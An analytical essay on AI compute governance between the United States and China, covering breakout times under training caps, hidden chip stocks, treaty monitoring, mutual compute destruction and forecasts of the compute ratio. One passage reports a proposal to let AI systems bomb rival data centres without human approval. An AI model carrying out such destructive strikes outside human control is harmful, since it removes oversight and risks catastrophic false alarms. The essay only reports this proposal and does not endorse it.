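Public methods are also available to anyone with hidden chips. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argues that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations undermines Plan A, because unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to use the best algorithms. A reply points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have taken more. Even so, 10,000 hidden H100s running at half their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about eight months with 16-bit arithmetic,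 or four with 8-bit. If governments could trace 98.5% of today's chips, as Plan A claims, 30 times as many chips would still escape tracing.

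## Chip stockpiles, factories and the speed of breaking out of a cap

A state that obeys a limit on training still has its chips, its data centres and the factories that make more chips. It can later abandon the limit, openly or in secret, and use all of them to train a forbidden model, aiming to gain a lead before its rival can respond. Arms-control specialists call this breakout. Two states could obey the same training cap and have equally good models, yet one could be days away from a better model and the other a month away.

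### How long a forbidden run takes

The length of a training run depends on its size and on the chips available:

breakout time = operations required / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would complete a run of 10^27 operations in

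10^27 / (500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds

or about 58 days. Such a run is 1,000 times the 2025 draft treaty's limit, and more than ten times the size of those behind most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Go back to the leader with 10 million H100-equivalents and the follower with 1 million. If each could put every chip it had into the same run, the three stock caps considered earlier would give these times:

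| Cap | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time | How long after the follower the leader can start and still finish first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at present levels | 2.9 days | 29 days | 26 days |
| Both halve | 5.8 days | 58 days | 52 days |
| Common ceiling of 2 million, once the follower has filled it | 14 days | 14 days | no time |

If the follower secretly broke out under the freeze, the leader could still finish first by noticing and responding within 26 days. If the leader broke out, the follower would finish 26 days later even if it noticed on the first day. Halving both stocks would double both the time the leader has to notice and the time it would have the new model to itself if it broke out. Under the common ceiling, the state that broke out first would get the new model first.

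A real breakout would take longer, because engineers would have to link the chips, test methods on smaller models and perhaps repeat a failed run. Inspectors could delay it further. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips might train a large model together over a network. They suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside connections that can carry a model's answers but not the heavier traffic of training. A leader could then keep most of its advantage in serving customers while losing some of its advantage in breakout. It could rewire the chips if it left the treaty openly, but this would take time and its rival would know.

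A state's chip factories also affect how quickly it could break out of a cap. A state that had scrapped all its chips but could make 100,000 H100-equivalents a month would finish the same run in less than four and a half months, if it used each chip as soon as it was made. Whether China could make chips that fast is a question for forecasters. Because new chips could speed up a breakout, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

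### What inspectors might miss

A secret breakout needs chips that the other side can't watch. Plan A claims that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because data centres are so large. Most of the chips are in sites as big as small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, according to Astral Codex Ten. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. New chips are easier to follow because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them.

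The AI Futures Project also estimated how much AI compute China could hide without giving the United States clear proof, assuming China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its own side competently. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the covert project.

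In the scenario, the hidden project has only about 500,000 chips, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo described how the group built this case in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. They imagined a site beneath a hydroelectric power station, worked out how much power it would need and how smugglers would get the chips there, and then estimated how fast its research would go.

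By the arithmetic above, the site could complete a run of 10^27 operations in 58 days. But about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in the open, 200 times as many as the site has. According to Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. At that rate, the hidden project would need about 40 years to do what the open projects could do in one. If research speeds up only with the square root of compute, it would need 14 years. Copying published methods would shorten both times. The group's own estimate of somewhat over a decade is therefore plausible.

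Its estimate of how many chips would stay hidden looks less secure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which is about 3% of even the larger world stock of autumn 2026. Indictments and press reports account for less than half of that total. Treaty inspectors would have better records than journalists do, but they might also face a government that was helping the smugglers.

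Kokotajlo argues that people who fear small hidden projects should fear the race even more. If a tiny share of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, large projects run in the open could probably do it in a few months. He is right about the danger both countries share, but his argument is less reassuring to a government that mainly fears its rival building superintelligence alone.

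### How growing compute shortens the response window

The response window is the time a state has to detect a breakout and respond before the lead is lost or becomes decisive. Gan's model of a pause with growing compute gives the shortest window that would allow the pause to hold.

The follower can close the gap through its own research and by copying the leader's methods (diffusion). Let a be the progress it makes each month through its own research, G the gap, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

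T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of what remains each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points. The follower starts at 16.6 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But there is less to copy as it gets closer, and with 10 points to go it gains only 4.7 points a month. It needs 12 months in all. In Gan's full version the follower's research also speeds up, but he sets the other numbers so that the answer is still 12 months.

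If the follower secretly breaks the pause, the leader's response window is this catch-up time minus however long the leader needs to restart its own programme. Let inspectors find violations at an average rate of m a month. Their chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the rival restarts and both countries race. Obeying is then at least as good as cheating when

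m ≥ ln[(undetected cheating − racing) / (obeying − racing)] / w

where each term is what that outcome is worth to the state. Gan uses 3.2 for undetected cheating, 2.5 for obeying and 1 for racing, so m has to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by obeying instead of racing, so m can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

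| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of obeying, after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The capability gap is the same in every row, but the follower's chips have multiplied. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, hence the limit of about 19 months given earlier. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause would fail at month 10.9. A detection system that takes ten months to raise the alarm would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

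The window shrinks only while the follower's capacity for research grows, so a cap on chip stocks would stop it from shrinking, though better methods could make it shrink again.

The deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds. At the start of the pause, inspectors need to find a violation only once every 31 months on average to make cheating not worth the risk for the follower, even though it would still succeed 68% of the time if it cheated. To cut that chance to 10%, the leader would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for.

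### Unequal compute and unequal stakes

A pause holds longer when the follower has less compute. In this table, the follower always starts six months behind, but the speed of its own research varies. Gan assumes research speed scales with the square root of compute, so each speed corresponds to a compute ratio.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Corresponding compute ratio | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the pause holds |
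| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 (baseline) | 58:1 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 14:1 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 6:1 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 2:1 | 6.0 months | never holds |
| 1.00 | 1:1 | 4.4 months | never holds |

The baseline assumes a follower much weaker than China. At the actual ratio of about 9:1, the follower's research would run at a third of the leader's speed, and the pause would last between 2.5 and 8 months. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the baseline follower. With such a follower, the two countries could start a pause only if monitoring were cheaper. At half the cost, the window would need to be only about 3.4 months, less than the 4.4 months an equal follower takes.

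A pause can last longer when compute is unequal, but it ends sooner when the two sides expect unequal shares of control from a race. In the baseline, each country expects half of the control over the world that superintelligence would bring. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from the pause and more from cheating successfully, and the pause lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. Gan treats compute and expected control separately, but a country with ten times the chips would surely expect more than half of the control, so a higher compute ratio might not lengthen a pause at all.

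A treaty could adjust the stakes without changing how many chips each side has. Suppose the follower expects 45% from a race, but the treaty credibly promises it half for as long as the pause lasts. By the same formulas, the pause then holds until about month 18. The treaty could promise the follower access to the leader's models or a share of the profits from AI.

A compute lead also does nothing to stop the leader from cheating. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out. If that window also shrinks because the leader's chips are multiplying, the pause ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Beijing would have good reason to worry about this, since the leader also breaks out fastest in the simple arithmetic.

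A more dangerous race doesn't necessarily make the pause stronger either, because the leader has to be willing to restart if the follower cheats. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his race simulations (about 80% if both countries race), the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so an agreement becomes possible at month 6.1 and stops being possible at month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but the pause is worth so little that it fails almost at once.

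These dates are not forecasts. Gan says the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the follower's 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But in his baseline, a leader that restarts after a full 36-month pause still reaches AI better than any human expert before a follower that cheated from the first day does.

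### Giving each side power over the other's chips

Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder. If ten times the compute makes research five times as fast, automated research that would have taken a year before this growth would take two weeks after a collapse of the deal in 2033, and less than a day after a collapse in 2040. A cheater could also start using every published method the governments had banned.

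The AI Futures Project's remedy is to let each country destroy the other's new compute, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the host countries would have their own interests. Hendrycks and colleagues already expect rivals to sabotage each other's AI projects, and Plan A would make this easier and less bloody. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that destroying compute should still have severe consequences, so that nobody does it over a tariff.

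The plan puts only chips built after the deal at risk of destruction. Each country keeps roughly its old stock in storage, out of its rival's reach. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than 2:1. Forethought calculates that if each country destroyed the other's new chips, the ratio would return to 10:1. This would give the United States some protection against parity if the deal failed, but China would keep the methods and probably the chip technology it had gained.

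The insurance works only if a country is willing to use it. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but Forethought points out that under Plan A the first strike is the punishment, so the same fear discourages the country that is supposed to punish. If the United States cheated, China could destroy both countries' new chips and return to a 10:1 disadvantage, or keep its chips and race from a 2:1 disadvantage. It might have only days to choose before the Americans copied their new models elsewhere or sent troops to guard the data centres. A strike would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies.

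Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not dare to act, but he argues that they would hold back only if they thought the new AI was probably safe and would not be used to conquer them. A government could also hold back because it was still undecided, and a few days of delay might be enough for it to lose.

Another objection is that the country that depends less on AI would gain by using the switch. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and that new compute supports 60% of the American economy and 40% of the Chinese one. Destroying all of that compute would cost the United States 60 and China 32, leaving China ahead 48 to 40. In Grieco's original formula, this outcome is worth −32 + 28k to Beijing, so it would be attractive if k were above about 1.14. In the repaired version, where a state gets nothing extra from being ahead, no value of k would make it attractive.

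The same act would increase the US lead over China in compute from 2:1 to 10:1. Washington could therefore fear that Beijing would use the switch to gain an industrial lead, and Beijing could fear that Washington would use it to restore its lead in chips. Making destruction harmful to both sides doesn't remove either fear if one side would lose much more than the other.

If the two countries stopped adding chips, there would be less to destroy. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. A state that broke out would then have to build its extra chips, which takes far longer than switching existing ones to a new task. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers to add chips, because nobody can take back an algorithm. A ban on new hardware would also keep the compute ratio roughly where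 it was when the ban began.

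## When each side would want to freeze the ratio

Governments would judge a freeze against the ratio they expect without one, so their forecasts also affect when they want it. Suppose the ratio is 10:1, close to the actual figure. A leader that expects it to fall to 4:1 should want a freeze soon, while it still has ten times the chips. A follower with the same forecast should stall, because each year of delay improves the ratio it could lock in. If both expect the ratio to rise to 15:1, the follower should want a freeze soon and the leader can wait.

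### Three pairs of forecasts

If both governments care only about the compute ratio, Washington accepts a freeze at or above the ratio it expects without a deal, and Beijing accepts a freeze at or below the ratio it expects without one.

| American forecast | Chinese forecast | Washington accepts | Beijing accepts | Both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:1 | 4:1 | 15:1 or higher | 4:1 or lower | nothing |
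| 4:1 | 15:1 | 4:1 or higher | 15:1 or lower | 4:1 to 15:1 |
| 8:1 | 8:1 | 8:1 or higher | 8:1 or lower | only 8:1 |

No ratio will satisfy both governments if each is confident about its future share of compute, but many will if both are pessimistic. If they share a forecast, freezing the ratio at the forecast level leaves neither with a smaller share than it expected, so each will sign only if the cap also brings an absolute gain, such as safety.

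Safety can also bridge a disagreement. Suppose each government would accept a ratio worse than its forecast by a factor of m in return for a safer world. With forecasts of 15:1 and 4:1, Washington then accepts anything from 15/m upwards and Beijing anything up to 4m. The two ranges meet when

15/m ≤ 4m, which means m ≥ √(15/4) ≈ 1.94

At an m of 2, both sides would accept a ratio between 7.5:1 and 8:1. The simplest treaty would freeze both sides where they are today, at 10:1, but that requires an m of only 1.5 from Washington and 2.5 from Beijing.

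Talking may not make the two sides' forecasts agree. Fearon writes that Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its untested army, but explaining this to the Russians would have helped them prepare. Beijing may have the same problem if its optimism rests on chipmaking progress that Washington hasn't seen. Revealing the progress might get it a better ratio, but would also show Washington which machines and suppliers to target with export controls.

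The length of the treaty matters too. An American official might expect a ratio of 15:1 in 2028 but 5:1 in 2036, after China has learned to build its own advanced chipmaking tools. That official could refuse a two-year freeze at 10:1 and still sign a ten-year one.

### Where the ratio is heading

American analysts mostly expect the lead to grow unless the United States sells China a lot of chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire multiplied the performance of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips by the number each company could make. In his central case, Huawei makes 1 million AI chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his high case doubles both figures. He assumes that Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year, to 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027.

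Even in the high case, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's output doubles, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. According to the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip will go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates how much compute each country would acquire in 2026 under different export rules. It assumes that American companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, up from 3.67 million in 2025, and that Chinese companies produce 167,000. The United States gets 75% of the American chips that don't go to China, and its partners get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American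 advantage in new compute is

6.89 × 0.75 / 0.167 ≈ 31

If smugglers bring 4% of American output to China, the advantage drops to between 11 and 12.

These are ratios of new compute, and they change the ratio of total stocks only gradually. The next table starts with 10 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1 million in China, and keeps the ratio of new compute constant as the American stock grows. The B30A in the third row is a chip with half the performance of the B300 that Nvidia wanted to sell to China.

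| Export policy | New compute, US to China | Total ratio once the American stock has doubled | Once it has quadrupled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exports, no smuggling | 31:1 | 15:1 | 20:1 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 11:1 | 10.6:1 | 10.9:1 |
| Limited B30A sales | 4:1 | 5.7:1 | 4.7:1 |
| Largest sales considered, by all American chipmakers | 1:1.1 | 1.7:1 | 1.2:1 |

Forecasts of 15:1 and of nearly 4:1 are therefore both reasonable, depending on assumptions about smuggling and American policy. Washington chose a middle course, declining to sell the B30A but approving the weaker H200. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would have about 9% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output, and that China could not make that much itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

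By the same measure, the 2 million H200s that the January 2026 rules could have allowed would carry about 6%. If Huawei made 4% as much as Nvidia, and the United States got 75% of the chips that Nvidia didn't sell to China, the American advantage in new compute would be

0.75 × (100 − 6) / (4 + 6) ≈ 7

Without any H200 sales, it would be about 19. The permitted sales could therefore have turned a growing lead into a shrinking one, which is why AI Frontiers thought the rules were probably too generous.

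Beijing has mostly not taken up the offer. IFP expected Chinese restrictions on American chips to be brief or limited if Beijing didn't want to fall further behind. McGuire called the refusal of an earlier chip, the H20, almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Yet Bessent reported few H200 orders in November 2026. A government that expected the ratio to be 15:1 in a few years would find it hard to turn down 2 million good chips. So unless Beijing values independence from Nvidia more than the chips, it may be more optimistic about its own industry than American analysts are.

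News from Huawei gives some support to the optimists. McGuire expected the company's first chip better than the H200, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei split it into two models, due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will come three quarters early, but Huawei also admitted that supply can't keep up. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei still trails Nvidia's top chips but is narrowing the gap with large clusters and its own memory.

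Memory could matter more than the launch dates. IFP estimated that Chinese factories would make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. It also cited estimates that 5% to 20% of the AI chips made for Huawei are usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. If Huawei's yield rose from 12.5% to 60%, the same factories would produce nearly five times as many working processors. An official in Beijing who expects memory supply and yield to improve could honestly forecast a much lower ratio than an official in Washington who expects neither to improve.

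Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast of market share, which doesn't show whether China is catching up in computing power. Chinese chips could fill 90% of a market that is badly short of chips. Spending suggests that China is falling further behind. McGuire put American cloud companies' investment in AI data centres at seven times that of their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027. Rhodium Group's figure for 2025 was already ten times.

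Washington's willingness to freeze the ratio also depends on how large a lead it wants. According to AI Frontiers, American officials before 2022 generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, then set the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". The second Trump administration has moved back towards a fixed margin, reportedly planning to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. A government that wants a fixed margin could freeze the ratio once it had that margin, while one that wants the largest possible lead has reason to do so only when it expects to lose ground.

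### Whether China would welcome a tie

Plan A relies on the follower's fear of falling behind. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal. China is losing that race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor", as Astral Codex Ten puts it. A tie is better for Beijing than any future in which it stays behind, so Plan A would improve its position even if it expected to narrow the gap on its own.

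However, Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors and let the United States destroy its new chips. One critic of Plan A doubts that it would agree. China trails in AI models by perhaps eight months, but it leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and it may catch up in AI as well. Even if it doesn't, an eight-month lead may not let the United States dominate, and if it would, Beijing may not realise this in time. The critic finds it hard to believe that a rising and confident power would decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive deals in history.

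Daniel Kokotajlo conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he thought the United States would then be more likely to want one, because the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

This answers only part of the objection. If China were catching up, Washington would want to stop the ratio from falling, but that is a reason to freeze it, and Plan A offers a tie. When both governments expect 4:1, the United States gains ground from any frozen ratio above 4:1 but loses ground at 1:1. If Beijing instead underestimates the danger of being a few months behind, the United States isn't falling behind, so it has no new reason to sign.

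Friedman says the terms would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and he thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse.

Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right about the piggybacking, an American slowdown would slow China too, and Washington would lose less of its lead by going first. China would also find it hard to overtake a country whose methods it was copying, so a tie would look better to Beijing.

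### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

A state that expects to fall behind may start a war rather than ask for a freeze. In Fearon's account of preventive war, such a state attacks while it is still relatively strong because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and they could not have relied much on a Russian promise of restraint, because Russia could have broken it as soon as it had the strength. An American promise in 2027 not to exploit an overwhelming lead in 2030 would have the same weakness.

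Powell (2006) works out how large the shift has to be. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning a war, Δ the amount by which that chance will grow, and d the share of the disputed stakes that fighting would destroy. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising state can later insist on (p + Δ)(1 − d) and leave it the rest. For governments that care about the long run, fighting first is better when

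(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

Δ > d / (1 − d)

| Share of the stakes that fighting destroys | Smallest shift that makes fighting first worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | about 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% or more | no possible shift |

A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the United States and China dispute, so by this rule neither should start one over a compute ratio. Sabotaging data centres would destroy much less, so a smaller shift could justify it.

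The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If fighting destroys 20% of the stakes, a shift of 0.3 in one step leads to war, but three steps of 0.1 don't. With small steps, the declining state can still fight next year at only slightly worse odds, so its rival has to keep offering it enough to prevent war. Chips accumulate over years, so a change in the compute ratio is fairly safe by this standard. A sudden advance in AI capability is more dangerous. In the earlier example with a step-shaped curve, passing the decisive level alone added 0.4. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it, mainly because neither side could commit to a settlement.

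A rising state can give up some of its strength in advance, which is a better option than promising not to use it. In the basic model of Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power*, where states can bargain over power itself, this always prevents war. Chadefaux cites the eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul, who kept the rebuilt French navy to two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. A compute cap can work the same way.

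Chadefaux also explains when this can fail. A state can't hand over knowledge or experience the way it can hand over ships, and the same is true of skill in training AI. Chips are useful for economic growth as well as for war, so a rising state that limits its chips also gives up wealth. It may be unwilling to give up enough if it cares less about the future than its rival does. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy, which can be patient, and an impatient rising democracy. If McGuire is right about chips, China fits the first description in compute and the United States fits the second. But Chadefaux warns that nobody can readily observe how patient a government is.

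### Ratios that change on a schedule

If both governments expect the same change in the ratio, a treaty can write that change into its caps. Suppose they agree that, without a treaty, the American lead in compute would fall from 10:1 to 4:1 in three years. A freeze at 10:1 would give the United States the whole benefit of stopping that change, so China would refuse or stall. The treaty could instead hold the United States at its present stock and raise China's allowance by about 36% a year, which would bring the ratio to 4:1 in three years.

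| Year | Leader's cap | Follower's cap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 million | 1 million | 10:1 |
| 1 | 10 million | 1.36 million | 7.4:1 |
| 2 | 10 million | 1.84 million | 5.4:1 |
| 3 | 10 million | 2.5 million | 4:1 |

Neither side then loses ground compared with its forecast, and each side's decision depends on whether the cap makes it better off in absolute terms. The schedule also removes China's reason to stall, because waiting a year wouldn't get it a better ratio. Monthly steps would keep each shift in power small.

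The ratio favors the leader most at the start of the schedule and the follower most at the end. After two years the United States could leave the treaty rather than let the ratio fall to 4:1. Beijing would know this when it signed, and might ask for something in advance, such as access to American models. Washington would worry that its response window shrinks as China's stock grows. Chadefaux adds that a new political leader may abandon a schedule that an earlier one accepted. Any schedule longer than about two years would outlast the Trump administration.

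Someone also has to measure the ratio. AI Frontiers criticises a proposal for US intelligence agencies to estimate it once a year, because they aren't set up for this kind of commercial intelligence and one mistake would distort a whole year of export decisions. Any chips sold by mistake would stay in use for several years. Treaty inspectors could count more accurately and more often, but a schedule for changing the ratio gives both sides a reason to dispute the count just before each change.

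No fixed schedule can satisfy both a United States that expects 15:1 and a China that expects 4:1, because they disagree about what the final ratio should be, but a conditional schedule might. The treaty could set the ratio for 2029 at 10:1 if Huawei's yields were still below 20%, and at 6:1 if they had passed 60%, with steps in between. Washington would expect to get 10:1 and Beijing 6:1. Each would accept a ratio 1.5 times worse than its forecast, whereas a single fixed ratio would require at least one side to accept a ratio at least 1.94 times worse.

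But each government would then try to influence the result. Beijing would spend heavily on its chip factories, which would also help it break out of the cap later. Washington would tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment to keep Chinese yields low until the deadline. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit changes to American export controls, which Washington now makes on its own.

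## Counting allies and third states

American export controls already reach chips in Malaysia and the Persian Gulf, and negotiators of a compute cap would have to decide which country's total to count those chips toward. Other countries also matter to relative-gains theory, because their presence might make Washington and Beijing less sensitive to each other's gains.

### Why more states could make gaps matter less

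Snidal granted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. But he found that they matter much less when more states compete, because a state that gains less than one partner may still gain more than all the others.

The earlier cap is worth 10 to one state and 16 to its rival, and the first state refuses it at a k of 2. If there is a second, equally important rival that stays out of the deal and gains nothing, the rivals gain 8 on average, which is less than the first state's 10, so the first state signs. It could also make the same deal with both rivals and gain 20 while each of them gains 16, as long as they make no such deal with each other.

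Snidal's result assumes that states compare absolute gains. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objects that they compare percentage gains. If a leader with 10 million chips and a follower with 1 million each add a million, the gap stays at 9 million, but the leader has grown by 10% and the follower by 100%, and the ratio has fallen from 10:1 to 5.5:1.

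Mosher also points out that new states nowadays come from the break-up of old ones. Suppose a country with 10 million chips has a rival of the same size, and a deal would give each another million, or 10%. The rival then splits into ten countries with 1 million chips each. The same deal with one of them still adds 10% to the first country's stock, but it doubles the partner's, so the deal looks more lopsided even though there are more states. Mosher concludes that relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions. People who argue about compute mostly use ratios, so measuring gains as percentages is probably closer to how officials would judge a cap. But a country with 2 million chips is much less of a threat than one with 11 million, however fast it has grown.

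### Whether AI has more than two players

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025 in the United States, 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. Economists measure market concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Here the result is equivalent to about 1.7 AI powers of equal size, so compute is more concentrated than if two states each held half. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states are central.

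Most of the other countries with AI compute are American allies or partners. Gaining on Germany would do little to reassure Washington if it had lost ground to China, and Beijing would probably see German gains as helping the American side. Gains on other countries can offset losses to the main rival only if those countries are also rivals, or could at least change sides. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, makes a related argument about trade. When there are several major powers and alliances are fluid, cooperating less is unlikely to make a state safer, so gaps in gains are less dangerous. The Gulf states, which host American data centres and have close ties to Beijing, come closest to being countries that could change sides.

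A cap also differs from trade in who benefits. *Which Synthesis?* (Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi, 2010) cites a finding by the political scientist Frank Grundig that relative gains obstruct cooperation more when nobody can be excluded from the benefits, as with a stable climate. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a benefit of this kind. Brazil, for example, would enjoy it without giving up any chips, and the United States couldn't make up for a poor bargain with China by offering the safety only to its allies.

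For now, then, AI belongs with the two-state case.

### How much compute the others have

Counting every country except China on the American side would raise the ratio by location only from 5.4:1 to 6.1:1. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI clusters. The European Union has promised up to five sites with around 100,000 chips each, but one OpenAI site in Texas was running about that many by December 2025.

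The study cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and argues that the United States can't supply all of that alone. It doesn't forecast how much compute the allies will have. A large data centre takes about 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Gulf couldn't host all the new capacity either. At full load, 100 gigawatts would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023. Iran also struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain.

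Data centre growth in Southeast Asia is more closely tied to China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites projections that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027, with TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, leasing 628 megawatts.

### The countries that make the chips

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter far more for their role in chip production than for their own stocks of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. South Korea also has advanced chip factories, and its companies are leading makers of high-bandwidth memory. Japanese, Dutch and American companies build the most advanced chipmaking machines.

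A production cap that counted chips by where they are made would fall mainly on Taiwan and barely constrain the United States, which designs the chips and buys most of them. Negotiators could instead count chips by designer or buyer, but they would still need Taiwan's cooperation to check the numbers. Beijing claims Taiwan and could hardly sign a text that listed the island as part of an American bloc.

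These countries can also change China's side of the ratio. If the Netherlands and Japan sold China better chipmaking machines, Huawei could make more chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the US Senate is considering proposals to force both countries to match American restrictions. A treaty that froze only American export controls would leave the Netherlands and Japan free to change theirs.

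### Location, owner and user

Negotiators could assign a chip to the country where it is located, the home country of the company that owns it, or the home country of whoever uses it. Suppose there are 10 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1 million in China, each owned and used at home. An American company owns another million in a Gulf state and rents all of them to a Chinese firm.

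| Counting rule | United States | China | Gulf state | US–China ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million | 10:1 |
| Owner | 11 million | 1 million | none | 11:1 |
| User | 10 million | 2 million | none | 5:1 |

If a treaty limits the United States to 10 million chips and China to 1 million, both countries comply under the location rule. Under the owner rule, the American company has to sell or scrap a million chips, and under the user rule, the Chinese firm has to give up its lease. Each government would therefore prefer a rule that counts the Gulf chips against the other's limit.

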